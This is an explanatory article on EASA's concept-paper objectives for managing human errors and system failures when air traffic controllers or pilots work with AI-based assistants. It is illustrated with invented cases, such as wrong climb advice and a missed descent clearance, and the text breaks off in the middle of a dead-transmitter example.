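# Error and Failure Management in Human-AI Teams: What EASA's Human-Factors Objectives Require and What Operators Can Do

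## The EASA framework and what it means by error and failure

Error and failure management in human-AI teams is the branch of human-factors engineering that deals with mistakes made when a person and an AI-based system share a task. Suppose an air traffic controller works with an assistant that predicts how fast aircraft will climb. A crew asks for a higher flight level, and the assistant wrongly recommends granting it. Because the aircraft is heavy and the afternoon is hot, it will still be climbing when it meets crossing traffic. The screen looks normal and no alert sounds. The controller, the pilots or a separate conflict warning system has to detect the error.

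The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the European Union. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets out what it expects of designers. The paper consists largely of objectives, which are numbered statements of what the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for a system, should achieve. Under most objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), a provisional account of how an applicant could meet the objective. In the human-factors chapter, objectives HF-26 to HF-30 cover managing errors, and HF-31 to HF-34 cover managing failures. HF-30 and HF-34 have no MOC yet.

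Human factors is one of four "building blocks" in the paper, along with trustworthiness analysis (which includes the safety assessment), AI assurance, and safety risk mitigation. In the controller's case, EASA deals with the assistant's wrong recommendation in several blocks and with the controller's response to it mainly in one.

None of this is law. EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and offers it to give applicants an early view of what the agency may expect. The material can still affect individual projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document it uses to settle an open question with one applicant. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements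 for a particular design.

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulatory material. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for that work, takes Issue 02 as the basis. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a draft rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and it presents the new specifications as aviation's response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September the draft was still waiting for EASA's responses, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. EASA (2026) also released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Issue 02 therefore remains the latest edition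 to have passed the proposal stage.

### The AI levels

The number of objectives that apply to a system depends partly on its AI level. EASA assigns the level based on what the system contributes to a task and how much authority stays with the end user, the person who operates the system in service. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
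|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A predicted climb rate on a controller's display |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under the end user's direction | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach |
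| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it for safety | Limited, upon an alert | A drone in a fleet whose operator can end its flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | Not applicable | A drone that inspects a runway with no one monitoring it |

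The examples for 1B to 3A come from EASA's discussion of the boundaries between levels. Those for 1A and 3B are illustrations that fit EASA's definitions.

The assistant in the opening case is Level 1B because it recommends a course of action and leaves the clearance to the controller. It also predicts climb rates, a 1A function, but the highest level a system reaches determines its classification, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. The level stays fixed for the life of the design, unlike the older idea of a level of automation, which can change during a flight as the crew switches modes or equipment degrades. The scheme is still changing slightly. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, which is not in Issue 02, for automated information handling that has no direct end user and no link to decisions.

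At both level 2A ("cooperation") and level 2B ("collaboration"), EASA fixes the allocation scheme, which is the full set of tasks that either the person or the system could do. The task allocation pattern is how those tasks are divided at a given moment. Designers set the patterns in advance at 2A, while the person and the system can rearrange them in real time at 2B. EASA's example is a descent in which the system manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. A pilot who has lost track of the current pattern can leave a task undone, believing the system is doing it, and this mistake becomes easier to make as the pattern changes more freely.

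For applicability, EASA sorts every objective in Issue 02 into one of four ranges: Levels 1A to 2B, 1B to 2B, 2A and 2B, or 2B alone. An applicant finds the range for each of the nine from a colour code in the tables of the chapter on proportionality. None of the nine extends to Level 3 in this issue. The wording of the objectives gives a rough idea of where each one matters:

- HF-26 and HF-28 to HF-30 concern interfaces, wrong inputs and feedback. A Level 1 tool can have trouble with all of these.
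- HF-27 concerns teamwork between the person and the system, and its MOC refers expressly to Levels 2A and 2B.
- HF-31, HF-32 and HF-34 concern information about a failure, possible remedies and failure logs. Nothing in them requires a system that acts by itself.
- HF-33 is different, since its MOC has the system carry out a remedy once the end user has confirmed it. That is closest to Level 2.

This is an inference from the text. The colour code decides the matter for an applicant, and it may well draw the line elsewhere.

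EASA also varies the objectives by assurance level, which aviation authorities assign to each function according to how bad its failure would be. For now, EASA will accept machine learning only outside the most critical functions. In aircraft, that rules out development assurance levels A and B, the top two. For unsupervised learning, where a model finds structure in unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D. So the nine objectives will first apply to systems whose failure should be survivable by design. This is sensible, but early service experience will provide little evidence about the hardest cases.

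### Errors of people and failures of systems

In the nine objectives, an error is mainly something the end user does, omits or misjudges, or something that goes wrong in the teamwork between user and system. A failure occurs in the system. EASA counts inaccurate predictions, delayed responses and complete unavailability among the effects of a failure. The wrong climb advice is therefore a failure, even though the software is running and every indicator is green.

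A failure can be announced or silent. An announced failure comes with an alert or a disconnection, so the end user knows at once that something has happened, though not always what. A silent failure triggers nothing, and the end user must notice it unaided. Under HF-31, the system should diagnose a failure and inform the end user, but it can only do this for a failure it has detected. It therefore cannot do so for the climb advice until a monitor detects the problem.

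If the controller accepts the advice, the case involves an error as well as a failure. The controller has made an error of commission, which means acting wrongly because automation advised it. EASA expects such errors to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. EASA describes a narrower version, in which the end user thinks the system will perform a task that the allocation pattern leaves to the end user.

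EASA also considers how AI may affect the older categories of human error. It expects slips, actions that differ from what the person intended, to matter more because end users will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve. Lapses of memory may take a new form, in which people stop looking up information because they believe the AI "has it covered". Mistakes may increase where people misread what the system proposes or give it too much weight. These expectations are plausible, but EASA cites no measurements for them in that passage.

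A larger source of confusion is that the engineers who will build these systems already use "error" in other senses. In AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on assessing the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, an error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure, and it may have been made years earlier, during design. In computing, a fault, such as a defect in the code, produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the machine. The error produces a failure when the wrong result reaches the user.

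| Vocabulary | Error | Failure | The wrong climb advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's human-factors objectives | A wrong action, omission or judgement, mainly by the end user | Loss or malfunction of the system, including wrong output | The advice is the failure; the controller's acceptance of it is the error |
| Aircraft safety assessment (AMC 25.1309) | A mistake that may cause a failure but is not one | A system or part no longer works as intended | Developers left hot-day climbs out of the training data (error); the advice is the failure |
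| Computing | A wrong internal state that a fault produces | The service that users receive departs from the correct one | A defect in the trained model (fault) gives a wrong climb rate in memory (error), then wrong advice on the screen (failure) |

The middle row is an analogy, since AMC 25.1309 covers aeroplanes and the assistant sits in a control centre, but the last column still shows where misunderstandings will start. The advice is a failure in all three vocabularies. "Error" applies to the controller in the first row, to the development team in the second and to a number in memory in the third. A software engineer who hears "error tolerance" may think of redundant computation, whereas HF-28 is about a system coping with a person's wrong input.

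### Where the AI's own errors go

EASA says that the AI's own mistakes need consideration, but in a note under HF-26 it assigns the work of making them rare to learning assurance, the part of AI assurance that controls data, training and testing. Learning assurance is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new data.

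Conventional aviation software needs no such process. Safety assessors treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not put a number on the reliability of software. To keep the risk of failure from development errors acceptably low, they rely on disciplined development, in which engineers write requirements, build to them and verify the result. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples, so much of the evidence has to come from them. EASA wants developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which they designed the machine-learning part of the system, and to collect data that represents it. They should measure the finished model on data kept separate from the training data and check how it behaves in adverse conditions. The model is frozen at approval because Issue 02 does not cover systems that keep learning in service.

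The result is statistical. One approach that EASA describes starts from the in-sample error, E_in, which is the model's error rate on the data that developers used to build it. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the rate to expect on new data in operation, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap:

E_out = E_in + generalisation gap

Developers can measure E_in directly, but they have to estimate the gap or put an upper bound on it, so the safety assessment needs a corresponding margin. EASA points out that these quantities are averages. A model can meet its target across a million climbs and still be wrong about a particular heavy aircraft on a hot afternoon, with nothing in its record to identify that case in advance.

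Whether a machine can catch the bad advice depends on whether the combination of weight and temperature lies inside the ODD. If it lies outside, a monitor on the inputs could detect that and raise an alert, so the failure would no longer be silent. EASA expects this kind of monitoring and considers it fairly simple for a few numerical inputs, but much harder for images or language. If the combination lies inside the ODD, the input monitor will not raise an alert, and the bad advice is one of the errors that the average already allows for.

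EASA's further defences for that situation include a confidence level shown with each output and a monitor that checks that outputs stay within set limits. Where developers cannot open the "black box" far enough to satisfy the learning-assurance or explainability objectives, EASA suggests a separate layer of protection. A monitor may shut down the AI function and hand over to a traditional backup, or the end user may be given the option to switch it off. That option helps only a controller who already suspects the advice. A wrong answer that has a high confidence level and falls within the normal range will pass the other checks and look to the controller like the correct recommendations before it.

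## The five objectives on error management

CS 25.1302, one of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, already addresses errors by flight crews. Its paragraph (d) requires the equipment crews use to enable them, as far as practicable, to manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service from people acting in good faith. The paragraph excludes errors of skill in manual control of the aeroplane. A designer therefore has to allow for a pilot who enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot but not, under this paragraph, for one who raises the nose too late on landing.

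EASA uses the paragraph as an example from one domain and extends the idea to every end user of an AI-based system, including controllers and maintenance staff. It also reconsiders the exclusion. EASA reads CS 25.1302 as leaving out slips in general, because a pilot should have the skill to operate the aircraft type. The rule's wording is narrower, and would not exclude the slip of a pilot who presses "accept" on the wrong prompt, because the pilot was not flying the aeroplane by hand.

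Whichever reading is right, people will have more chances to slip as they approve more outputs. In an invented example, a controller who approves 200 outputs per shift and presses the wrong key once in a thousand approvals would slip once every five shifts on average. With 400 approvals per shift, that would rise to once every two and a half shifts. A slip may also be harder to catch before it takes effect at Level 2A, because the system may carry out the approved action at once. At Level 1B, the controller still has to pass the clearance to the crew and may notice the slip while speaking.

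### What kinds of error EASA expects

EASA lists several ways AI could lead people into error, starting with over-reliance. As systems become more reliable and more common, end users will depend on them without fully understanding their limits, and will be more likely to make errors when the system fails. Improving a model therefore reduces its mistakes but may make its users worse at catching the ones that remain.

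Some decisions may be too complex to check because the system draws on far more data than its user can take in, which leaves the user prone to errors of judgement. An answer is also hard to verify if the user cannot see how the system reached it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) goes further than EASA, stating that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI system's calculations unless the system also explains them. Without an explanation, a pilot can only compare the answer with other evidence, or accept or reject it without checking.

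EASA also expects new failure modes, since systems will take on a wider range of tasks in more combinations. End users may not be trained to recognise a failure that spreads from one function to another. New interfaces will cause new kinds of misreading. Bias in the training data can also lead to bad decisions if learning assurance does not remove it, although this problem starts with the developers.

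EASA then considers the classical categories of human error. It expects errors of commission, errors of omission and slips to matter more with AI, for the reasons already given. It does not expect AI to reduce the effects of lapses (forgetting), which is a modest claim given how often designers promote automation as a memory aid. It also identifies a cause of mistakes that conventional equipment lacks. If developers do not update the data a system learned from, its advice can become outdated and mislead people who follow it correctly.

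Most of these concerns are about people accepting output that they cannot or do not check. EASA says its five objectives address, at a generic level, all the types of error it has described. Following one error through all five helps test that claim.

An approach controller works with a Level 2A assistant that sends routine descent clearances to arriving aircraft by data link, a text channel to the cockpit. Under the task allocation pattern, the controller handles any descent that crosses the departure route. An aircraft arriving from the south needs to descend across that route. The controller has just watched the assistant clear six arrivals in a row, assumes it will clear this one too, and turns to a departing flight. Nobody clears the aircraft to descend, so it stays at its present level and is soon too high for a normal approach and close to other traffic.

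### HF-26: errors that the design invites

Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise the likelihood of "design-related end-user errors". The idea that equipment can cause mistakes dates from the beginnings of human factors as a field. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* recounts that during the Second World War, Alphonse Chapanis traced many pilot errors to cockpit layout. In some aircraft the landing-gear control sat next to the bomb release, with tragic results on landing. Until then, people had generally believed that training and strength of character could prevent such mistakes.

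EASA's more modern examples are a layout that leads to a poor scan of the instruments and a task that makes the user read a value in one field, remember it and type it into another. EASA wants data scientists, domain experts, ethicists and user-experience designers, at a minimum, to work on the design together. They should establish what users need or, if nobody has used that kind of tool before, how people will interact with it. The interface should be simple and use familiar terms. Designers should also analyse likely human errors, remove their causes where they can, and test the system with as broad a range of expected users as possible.

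Suppose the screen in the example shows every arriving aircraft with the same symbol, whoever is responsible for its next clearance. The controller then has to remember the allocation pattern to work out who is responsible for each flight. User trials could reveal the problem, and marking each label "yours" or "assistant" would largely solve it. This is the most useful point to act, because every later defence has to catch an error that the mark might have prevented.

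EASA does not say how rare an error must become to satisfy "minimise". That is understandable in guidance meant for maintenance tools as well as cockpits, but the applicant and the agency will have to settle the question for each project.

### HF-27: errors of human-AI resource management

Airlines have long trained crews in crew resource management (CRM), which means making effective use of everything available to them, including equipment, procedures and other people. The training covers skills such as communication, decision-making and teamwork. Aviation also builds second checks into the work. Flight decks have two pilots, controllers often work in pairs, and maintenance organisations require someone to sign off a job.

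EASA sees a need for an equivalent for people and AI-based systems, which it calls human-AI resource management (HAIRM). Under HF-27, the applicant should minimise the likelihood of errors related to it. EASA introduces the term by analogy and never defines it exactly, so the MOC's examples have to do most of the work:

- The end user does not follow the task allocation pattern. The applicant should make clear which pattern is in force and list exhaustively which tasks belong to the system and which to the user.
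- Teamwork breaks down because of poor communication, a lack of trust or badly defined tasks.
- Cross-checks are incomplete or wrong. If an AI-based system replaces a person, the operator's procedures need a review to ensure at least the effectiveness of two human team members.
- The person and the system misunderstand each other. For this, EASA refers to HF-11 to HF-13, which deal with misunderstandings in spoken natural language.
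- The user's picture of the situation differs from the system's. The applicant should use trials to show that the two correspond.
- Authority over a decision is unclear. Here EASA only notes that a Level 2B system will be able to argue for the outcome it prefers.

The missed descent clearance matches the first of these almost exactly. An exhaustive list of tasks would help, but a controller with ten aircraft on the frequency needs more than a list in a manual. The pattern has to be visible for each flight, so HF-26 and HF-27 lead to the same label on the screen.

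The comparison with two human team members may be the most demanding part of HF-27, because it gives the applicant a benchmark. If the assistant has replaced a second controller, who might have noticed the aircraft still flying level and asked about it, the applicant has to show that the new arrangement catches the omission at least as often. On the last item, EASA describes a capability but does not say how to resolve a dispute, so an applicant for a Level 2B system would have to write that rule.

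The example is also harder at Level 2B, because the allocation pattern can change in real time. In the MOC for HF-09, EASA distinguishes large adjustments, such as a pilot handing over radio communication for the rest of the flight, from small ones, such as asking the system to run a single check. A controller could hand over every descent to the assistant during a busy period and take some back twenty minutes later. The controller might then expect the assistant to clear the aircraft from the south because they correctly remember an arrangement that no longer applies.

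Some cross-references in this part of Issue 02 appear to be misnumbered. For advice on team roles, HF-27 refers readers to the MOC for HF-25, which is about adapting the channel of communication. HF-26 seems a better fit. The introduction to HF-28 also refers to errors that occur despite "HF-25 to HF-28", although it comes before HF-28 itself. Applicants building a compliance table should identify each objective by its subject and confirm the numbers with EASA.

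### Checks in both directions: HF-04 and HF-07

Two objectives from the chapter on teaming also deal with error. Under HF-04, the system should request a cross-check from the end user when it takes a decision that the procedures require someone to validate. EASA bases this on the "two man rule", under which one person checks another's decision before it takes effect. The rule catches some errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. To preserve both benefits, the system should supply information early enough for the user to intervene, in an amount the user can absorb, and through a channel that is free at that moment.

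HF-04 does not help with the missed clearance, because the assistant made no decision that anyone could validate. Where it does apply, each validation is another approval, and so another opportunity for the slips that EASA expects to increase. A cross-check is also only as good as the information the user bases it on. If the controller's only source for an aircraft's climb rate is the assistant, approving the assistant's climb advice does little to verify it.

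HF-07 reverses the roles, so the system should detect poor decisions by the end user in time-critical situations, raise an alert and help. EASA sensibly judges a decision only by the information the person had and the goals they had to balance. Most operational decisions do not need to be perfect because later ones can correct them, but under time pressure there may be no chance to do so.

To meet HF-07, the system has to do several things in sequence:

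1. Recognise that the situation is time-critical, for instance from the phase of flight, the rate at which the user is operating the system or stress in the user's voice.
2. Work out where the user's decision will lead and what the alternatives are.
3. Identify an option that would achieve the goal better.
4. Present it in a form that suits the time available.
5. Leave the user enough time to act on it.

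EASA gives no figures for how reliably voice stress reveals a hurried decision and sets no limit on false alerts. The missing limit is the more serious omission. In the case of the heavy aircraft on a hot afternoon, the assistant wrongly predicts that the climb is safe. If the controller accepts the advice, the assistant has no basis for an alert. If the controller distrusts it and keeps the aircraft at its level, the assistant could issue an HF-07 alert that labels this correct decision as poor and proposes the climb again, which would encourage an error of commission. This risk arises whenever the same model gives the advice and judges the controller's response, and HF-07 does not require the two functions to be independent.

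A related tension arises with HF-27, which requires the applicant to show that the system's picture of the situation corresponds to the user's. The system can correct the user only if the two pictures can differ. The MOC for HF-03, on shared situation awareness, adds that the shared picture should reflect the end user's and that the system should be able to modify its own on request. If a system adopts a controller's mistaken belief that an aircraft has its clearance, it cannot warn that nobody has given one. The objectives are compatible if the system tracks what the user appears to believe, compares it with the data and shows the difference. EASA does not spell this out, and an applicant who aims only for agreement in the trials could produce a system that cannot give the warning.

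### HF-28: tolerating errors

The first two objectives aim to prevent errors. Under HF-28, the system should tolerate the errors that still happen, which EASA explains as continuing to perform as intended despite the user's error. The interface should make mistakes easy to correct. When an input is inappropriate, the system should tell the user in time to change it. It should also check that the input has the expected format, such as digits in a numeric field, and if not, explain what was wrong and ask for the data again.

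None of this helps with the missed clearance, because the controller has typed nothing to check or re-enter. A fuller form of tolerance might be for the assistant to send the clearance itself, but that would break the allocation pattern, and the controller might issue a different clearance at the same moment. It is safer for the system to prompt the controller early enough for a late descent, so that the error leads to little more than a few minutes of level flight.

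HF-28 also calls for a log of the end user's errors. EASA considers it vital that the log survive a system shutdown and be deleted only at the operator's request. Analysts should then look for common patterns and improve the system. For the missed clearance, a log could show whether the error is common. One controller who overlooks a southern arrival may have been tired, but if twenty do so in a month, the allocation pattern probably needs redesign.

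People may not accept such a log. For decades, pilots in the United States have reported their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in return for immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests revisiting the question of immunity, because AI-based systems may report deviations automatically. A controller's error log raises the same problem. Under HF-28, EASA does not say who may read the log or whether an employer may use it against the controller. If controllers fear that, they have a reason to work around the system, and the log will be less useful for EASA's purpose.

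### HF-29: opportunities to detect the error

Under HF-29, the design should provide opportunities to detect errors that the end user makes while interacting with the system. For example, the system can display or read back an entry before acting on it, so that the user can correct or cancel it. It can also give an error message that explains what was wrong. If the user makes a correction, EASA wants the system to suggest a new value where appropriate, accept the correction by the same method of entry or a different one, confirm the revised value, and allow another attempt if that value is also wrong.

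EASA's remaining method, which it calls "usage patterns", is the relevant one for the example. The system flags when an expected input is missing. In EASA's illustration, an aircraft enters a terminal manoeuvring area, the busy airspace around major airports, where a change of radio frequency would be normal. If nobody makes the change, the system can point this out.

The same method could catch the missed descent. The assistant would need information on whether the controller is responsible for this clearance, when the aircraft has to start down, and whether the controller has already given the clearance by voice. An assistant connected only to the data link would flag every descent that the controller cleared over the radio, and after a morning of false reminders the controller would probably stop reading them. Speech recognition could detect the spoken clearances, but it would make mistakes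 of its own. A simpler design would issue a reminder only after radar data showed that the aircraft had failed to descend, but that would leave less time to recover.

### HF-30: informing the user

HF-30 is a single sentence stating that, once an error is detected, the system should provide efficient means to inform the end user. It has no means of compliance (MOC), so "efficient" has no agreed meaning. It also does not specify whose error it covers, though its place in the chapter suggests the end user's.

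An applicant can use guidance from neighbouring objectives. Under HF-24, EASA suggests using voice when a person's hands are busy, and visual or tactile signals when the person is already listening to something. Under HF-14, a system that speaks should not interrupt a conversation unless its message is more urgent. In the example, the controller is talking to a departing flight, so a visual signal on the label of the southern arrival would be the natural choice. If the controller has not responded as the deadline approaches, the system could add a sound.

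A message's content matters at least as much as its channel. "Input error" would make the controller look for a typing mistake. "Descent not cleared: yours" identifies the task, its state and the person responsible, which corrects the false belief that caused the omission. HF-30 does not guide designers towards the better message, although a good user trial under HF-26 might.

### Misplaced trust

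The five objectives address the missed clearance reasonably well. HF-26 and HF-27 give the applicant good reasons to label each flight with the party responsible for it, and one of the methods under HF-29 could catch the omission if the label fails. The results differ for other errors. The cases in the table below are illustrations, and the right-hand column applies the methods EASA lists under HF-28 and HF-29.

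| What the controller does | Type of error | What the checks would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Types letters where the system expects a flight level | Slip | The format check rejects the entry and the system asks for another |
| Types flight level 230 instead of 320 | Slip | The format is valid, but a readback gives the controller a chance to notice |
| Approves a prompt for the wrong aircraft | Slip | A display of the callsign gives the controller a chance to notice before the system acts |
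| Leaves a clearance to the assistant by mistake | Omission | The system can flag the missing clearance, if it knows when the clearance is due |
| Accepts the wrong climb advice | Commission | Nothing: the entry is valid and the readback matches what the controller meant |

In the first three rows, the controller's action differs from the controller's intention, and a readback works by showing the two side by side. In the last row, the controller meant to approve the climb and did so, but the intention was wrong because the assistant's advice was wrong. Checking the entry cannot reveal this error. Detecting it takes separate evidence about the aircraft, such as an independent calculation of its climb, or a controller who has reason to doubt the assistant.

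So the guidance is most specific about the oldest problems. Format checks and prompts to re-enter data would suit any computer system of the past forty years. They are still useful, because a model given the wrong aircraft weight will probably predict the wrong climb rate, however well its developers trained it. But EASA's own typology puts over-reliance first, and HF-28 and HF-29 offer almost nothing against the errors of commission that over-reliance causes. The claim that the objectives address every type of error is therefore true only in a very general sense.

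Other parts of the concept paper narrow the gap. Under EXP-18, an explainability objective, training should include procedures for responding when a monitor indicates that the system is outside its operational design domain or that confidence in an output is low. Under EXP-19, the user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Both depend on a monitor detecting the problem. HF-15 addresses trust more directly. A system that speaks natural language should provide information about its capabilities and limitations because, as EASA observes, a "human-like" manner can lead people to expect too much of it. The same reasoning would apply to a display without speech that has a long record of being right, but HF-15 covers only systems that speak.

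None of the five objectives deals directly with reliance. An applicant could measure how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice, and treat both as properties of the design. The user testing under HF-26 could include these measurements if the trials contained deliberately wrong recommendations, and applicants could draw on decades of experiments on over-reliance. But EASA does not ask for the measurements there. A team could test its interface thoroughly with an assistant that never errs during the trial, satisfy much of the MOC, and still learn nothing about the error that EASA lists first.

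Too little trust deserves as much attention as too much. Section 4.4 of Issue 02 mentions it only in passing, as one cause of a breakdown in teamwork. EASA treats the two more evenly in its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, warning that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question suits the climb advice better than anything in HF-28 or HF-29, because to answer it the applicant must explain how a busy controller is supposed to know that a plausible recommendation is wrong.

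### Whether Proposed Issue 03 changes this

There is no clear sign that Proposed Issue 03 closes the gap. EASA does not mention the error-management objectives in its announcement of the draft. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the human-factors block is now called "human-centred design". It also describes new ideas for Level 3, including remote oversight, where a person intervenes only after an alert. Those ideas address supervisors who are absent or far away, rather than a controller who is present and attentive but accepts bad advice because they have been given no reason to doubt it.

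A more promising hint comes from the work on EASA's ethics objectives. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller that invites comments on the draft rule, includes the note "Overreliance pushed to HF4AI", which presumably stands for human factors for AI. Moving overreliance there would put it next to the objectives on error, where designers of interfaces and user trials are more likely to deal with it. The note does not specify the new wording or whether an applicant would have to measure anything.

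EASA expanded its material on error management from about two pages in the 2023 draft of Issue 02 to about five in the final version, so applicants should compare the wording and numbering of HF-26 to HF-30 with the new draft, and again with the final Issue 03, before they build a compliance plan on them. Meanwhile, a team working from Issue 02 can include wrong recommendations in its user trials without waiting for an objective to require it.

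## The four objectives on failure management

When a controller accepts wrong climb advice from an AI system, the error-management objectives cover the acceptance and the failure-management objectives cover the advice. EASA gives failures much less space than errors: Section 4.5 of Issue 02, which contains HF-31 to HF-34, is little more than a page long. Its guidance starts after the system has detected that something is wrong. That is reasonable for a dead radio transmitter, but much less so for a landing aid that puts the runway in the wrong place, because the system may not detect the failure.

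### What each objective asks for

Under HF-31, the system should be able to diagnose a failure and present the pertinent information to the end user. The MOC lists what went wrong, why it happened and how it affected the system's performance or output. The effect on the output is probably the most useful to a busy controller. Unlike "trajectory module fault", the message "climb predictions unreliable since 14:10" shows which advice to distrust, including advice the controller has already acted on.

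Designers will probably have to consider more than EASA's examples of wrong, late or missing output. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) analyse a hypothetical assistant that recommends changes to an airport's landing sequence. Some of the failures they find can occur even when no single recommendation is wrong. The recommended order may keep changing because of small differences in the input. The controller may also be unable to understand a recommendation in time. If that keeps happening, Larwood and colleagues suggest, the controller may start to ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding it.

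Under HF-32, the system should be able to propose a solution. According to the MOC, end users should, where applicable, have a contingency plan or workaround, such as a backup system, a manual process or another source of information, with clear instructions for using it. They should also have an estimate of how long the repair will take, updates on its progress and a source of support.

HF-33 covers carrying out the solution. The system proposes a solution, the end user confirms it, and the system then resolves the failure. The system should also accept the end user's request to perform an action. Confirmation keeps the decision with the end user, but EASA does not say what they should check before confirming or what should happen if the solution does not work.

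Under HF-34, the system should tell the end user that its failures are logged for later analysis. Read literally, the objective covers only this notice, and the duty to record comes from the explainability objectives. EXP-08 includes the results of the system's monitoring in the data to record, and under EXP-09 the applicant should provide the means to record what the system did and how the end user interacted with it. A log of detected failures has no entry for silent failures, such as wrong climb advice that nobody noticed. With a full recording of inputs and outputs, analysts could later find the bad predictions by comparing the predicted climbs with those the aircraft flew.

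### Colour and sound

EASA expects colours or sounds, including speech, to draw the end user's attention to a failure. Both must fit the design philosophy of the surrounding equipment and the existing rules. EASA gives the example of CS 25.1322, the certification specification on flight crew alerts in large aeroplanes, which it cites for the use of red in alerts and warnings.

An urgent failure of an AI-based system should look like the other urgent warnings on the flight deck, and routine messages should look different. In its guidance on gesture control, EASA tells designers to avoid red when the system is only acknowledging a command. Similarly, if a confidence indicator turned red whenever confidence dipped, pilots would see red several times a flight with nothing to act on.

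Sounds have to fit the priorities already set for the other auditory warnings. EASA notes that simultaneous spoken messages may mask one another. The designer must decide in advance which message the crew hears first if, for example, a landing aid loses track of the runway during a terrain warning. Section 4.5 does not rank AI failures by urgency, so each applicant has to rank them. Losing landing guidance close to the ground may require immediate action, whereas a missing radio frequency suggestion is a nuisance.

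Applicants have no equivalent rule to follow for control rooms. According to EASA, the EU regulation on air traffic management does not require equipment design to account for human factors. Applicants can therefore rely only on non-binding guidance and the conventions of existing displays.

### How the system is supposed to find the failure

The chapter on teaming gives the most detailed account of diagnosis. HF-06 applies to complex situations in abnormal operations, which include system failures, the loss of an external input and extreme weather. The system should identify the problem and share its diagnosis, the root cause, a strategy for resolving the problem and the operational consequences. It should first determine which of its functions the problem affects, and in which of three ways. The examples and evidence in the table are illustrative.

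| Condition under HF-06 | Example with the climb assistant | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is not functioning | The predictions stop updating | A timer detects that no new output has arrived |
| It functions but gives inappropriate output | It predicts 1,500 feet per minute for an aircraft that will manage 900 | A separate calculation, or radar data once the climb has begun |
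| It could function, but its information is unreliable | It receives the wrong aircraft weight | A comparison with another source of the weight |

Ordinary software can handle the first row and much of the third. The second row is the difficult one.

HF-06 also covers the strategy that follows the diagnosis, which may be to withdraw the AI-based system, suspend the current allocation scheme or restart a service with an emergency checklist. Withdrawal leaves the end user in a "degraded mode", without information they may have relied on. EASA wants the system to point out consequences the user may not be aware of. The system should diagnose only within the remit its task allocation pattern gives it.

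EASA wrote the teaming objectives with Level 2B in mind. HF-06 may therefore not apply to a Level 1B climb assistant, but HF-31 may still require a diagnosis, and the applicant would not have the list of conditions to guide that diagnosis.

The explainability objectives cover the monitors that could supply a diagnosis. EXP-05 covers monitoring of the range and distribution of the inputs, EXP-06 the outputs and EXP-07 the confidence in the outputs. EXP-19 covers timely warnings to the end user based on this monitoring, and EXP-18 covers training in how to respond. A pilot who reads "confidence 62%" needs to know whether to continue, check another instrument or stop using the system.

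A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows why EXP-19 is needed. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was supervising it. According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), the designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the computer vision system struggled to identify a potential threat, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted. The article attributes the death directly to these two decisions. It describes a "latent functionality gap", in which engineers overestimate a system and a person unexpectedly has to step in without the time or resources to do so. Here, the car had evidence of the problem that an alert could have passed to the driver. Conventional equipment can have a similar gap, as the missing alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

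The chapter on safety risk mitigation covers the last line of defence. Under SRM-01, the applicant should decide whether gaps in explainability and learning assurance call for an extra layer of protection. This is more likely at higher AI levels and in more critical functions, and also depends on service experience. SRM-02 covers the extra layer, which can be an off switch for the end user or a monitor that "passivates" the AI (makes it harmless) while a traditional backup takes over.

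### A dead transmitter

EASA illustrates HF-06 with an AI-based system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice. The system should be able to determine that a transmitter is not working and that its messages are not going out. The details below are invented, but they follow the order of the objectives:

1. The assistant tells an aircraft to turn left and receives no readback, the repetition with which a pilot confirms a clearance. Two other aircraft also fail to answer.
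2. The assistant checks the radio equipment, which reports no transmitted power. The root cause is therefore the transmitter.
3. Under HF-31, the controller receives an alert: "Transmitter 1 failed. Three clearances not sent." The alert lists the callsigns.
4. Under HF-06, the assistant adds the consequence. All three aircraft are still following their previous clearances, and two of them are converging.
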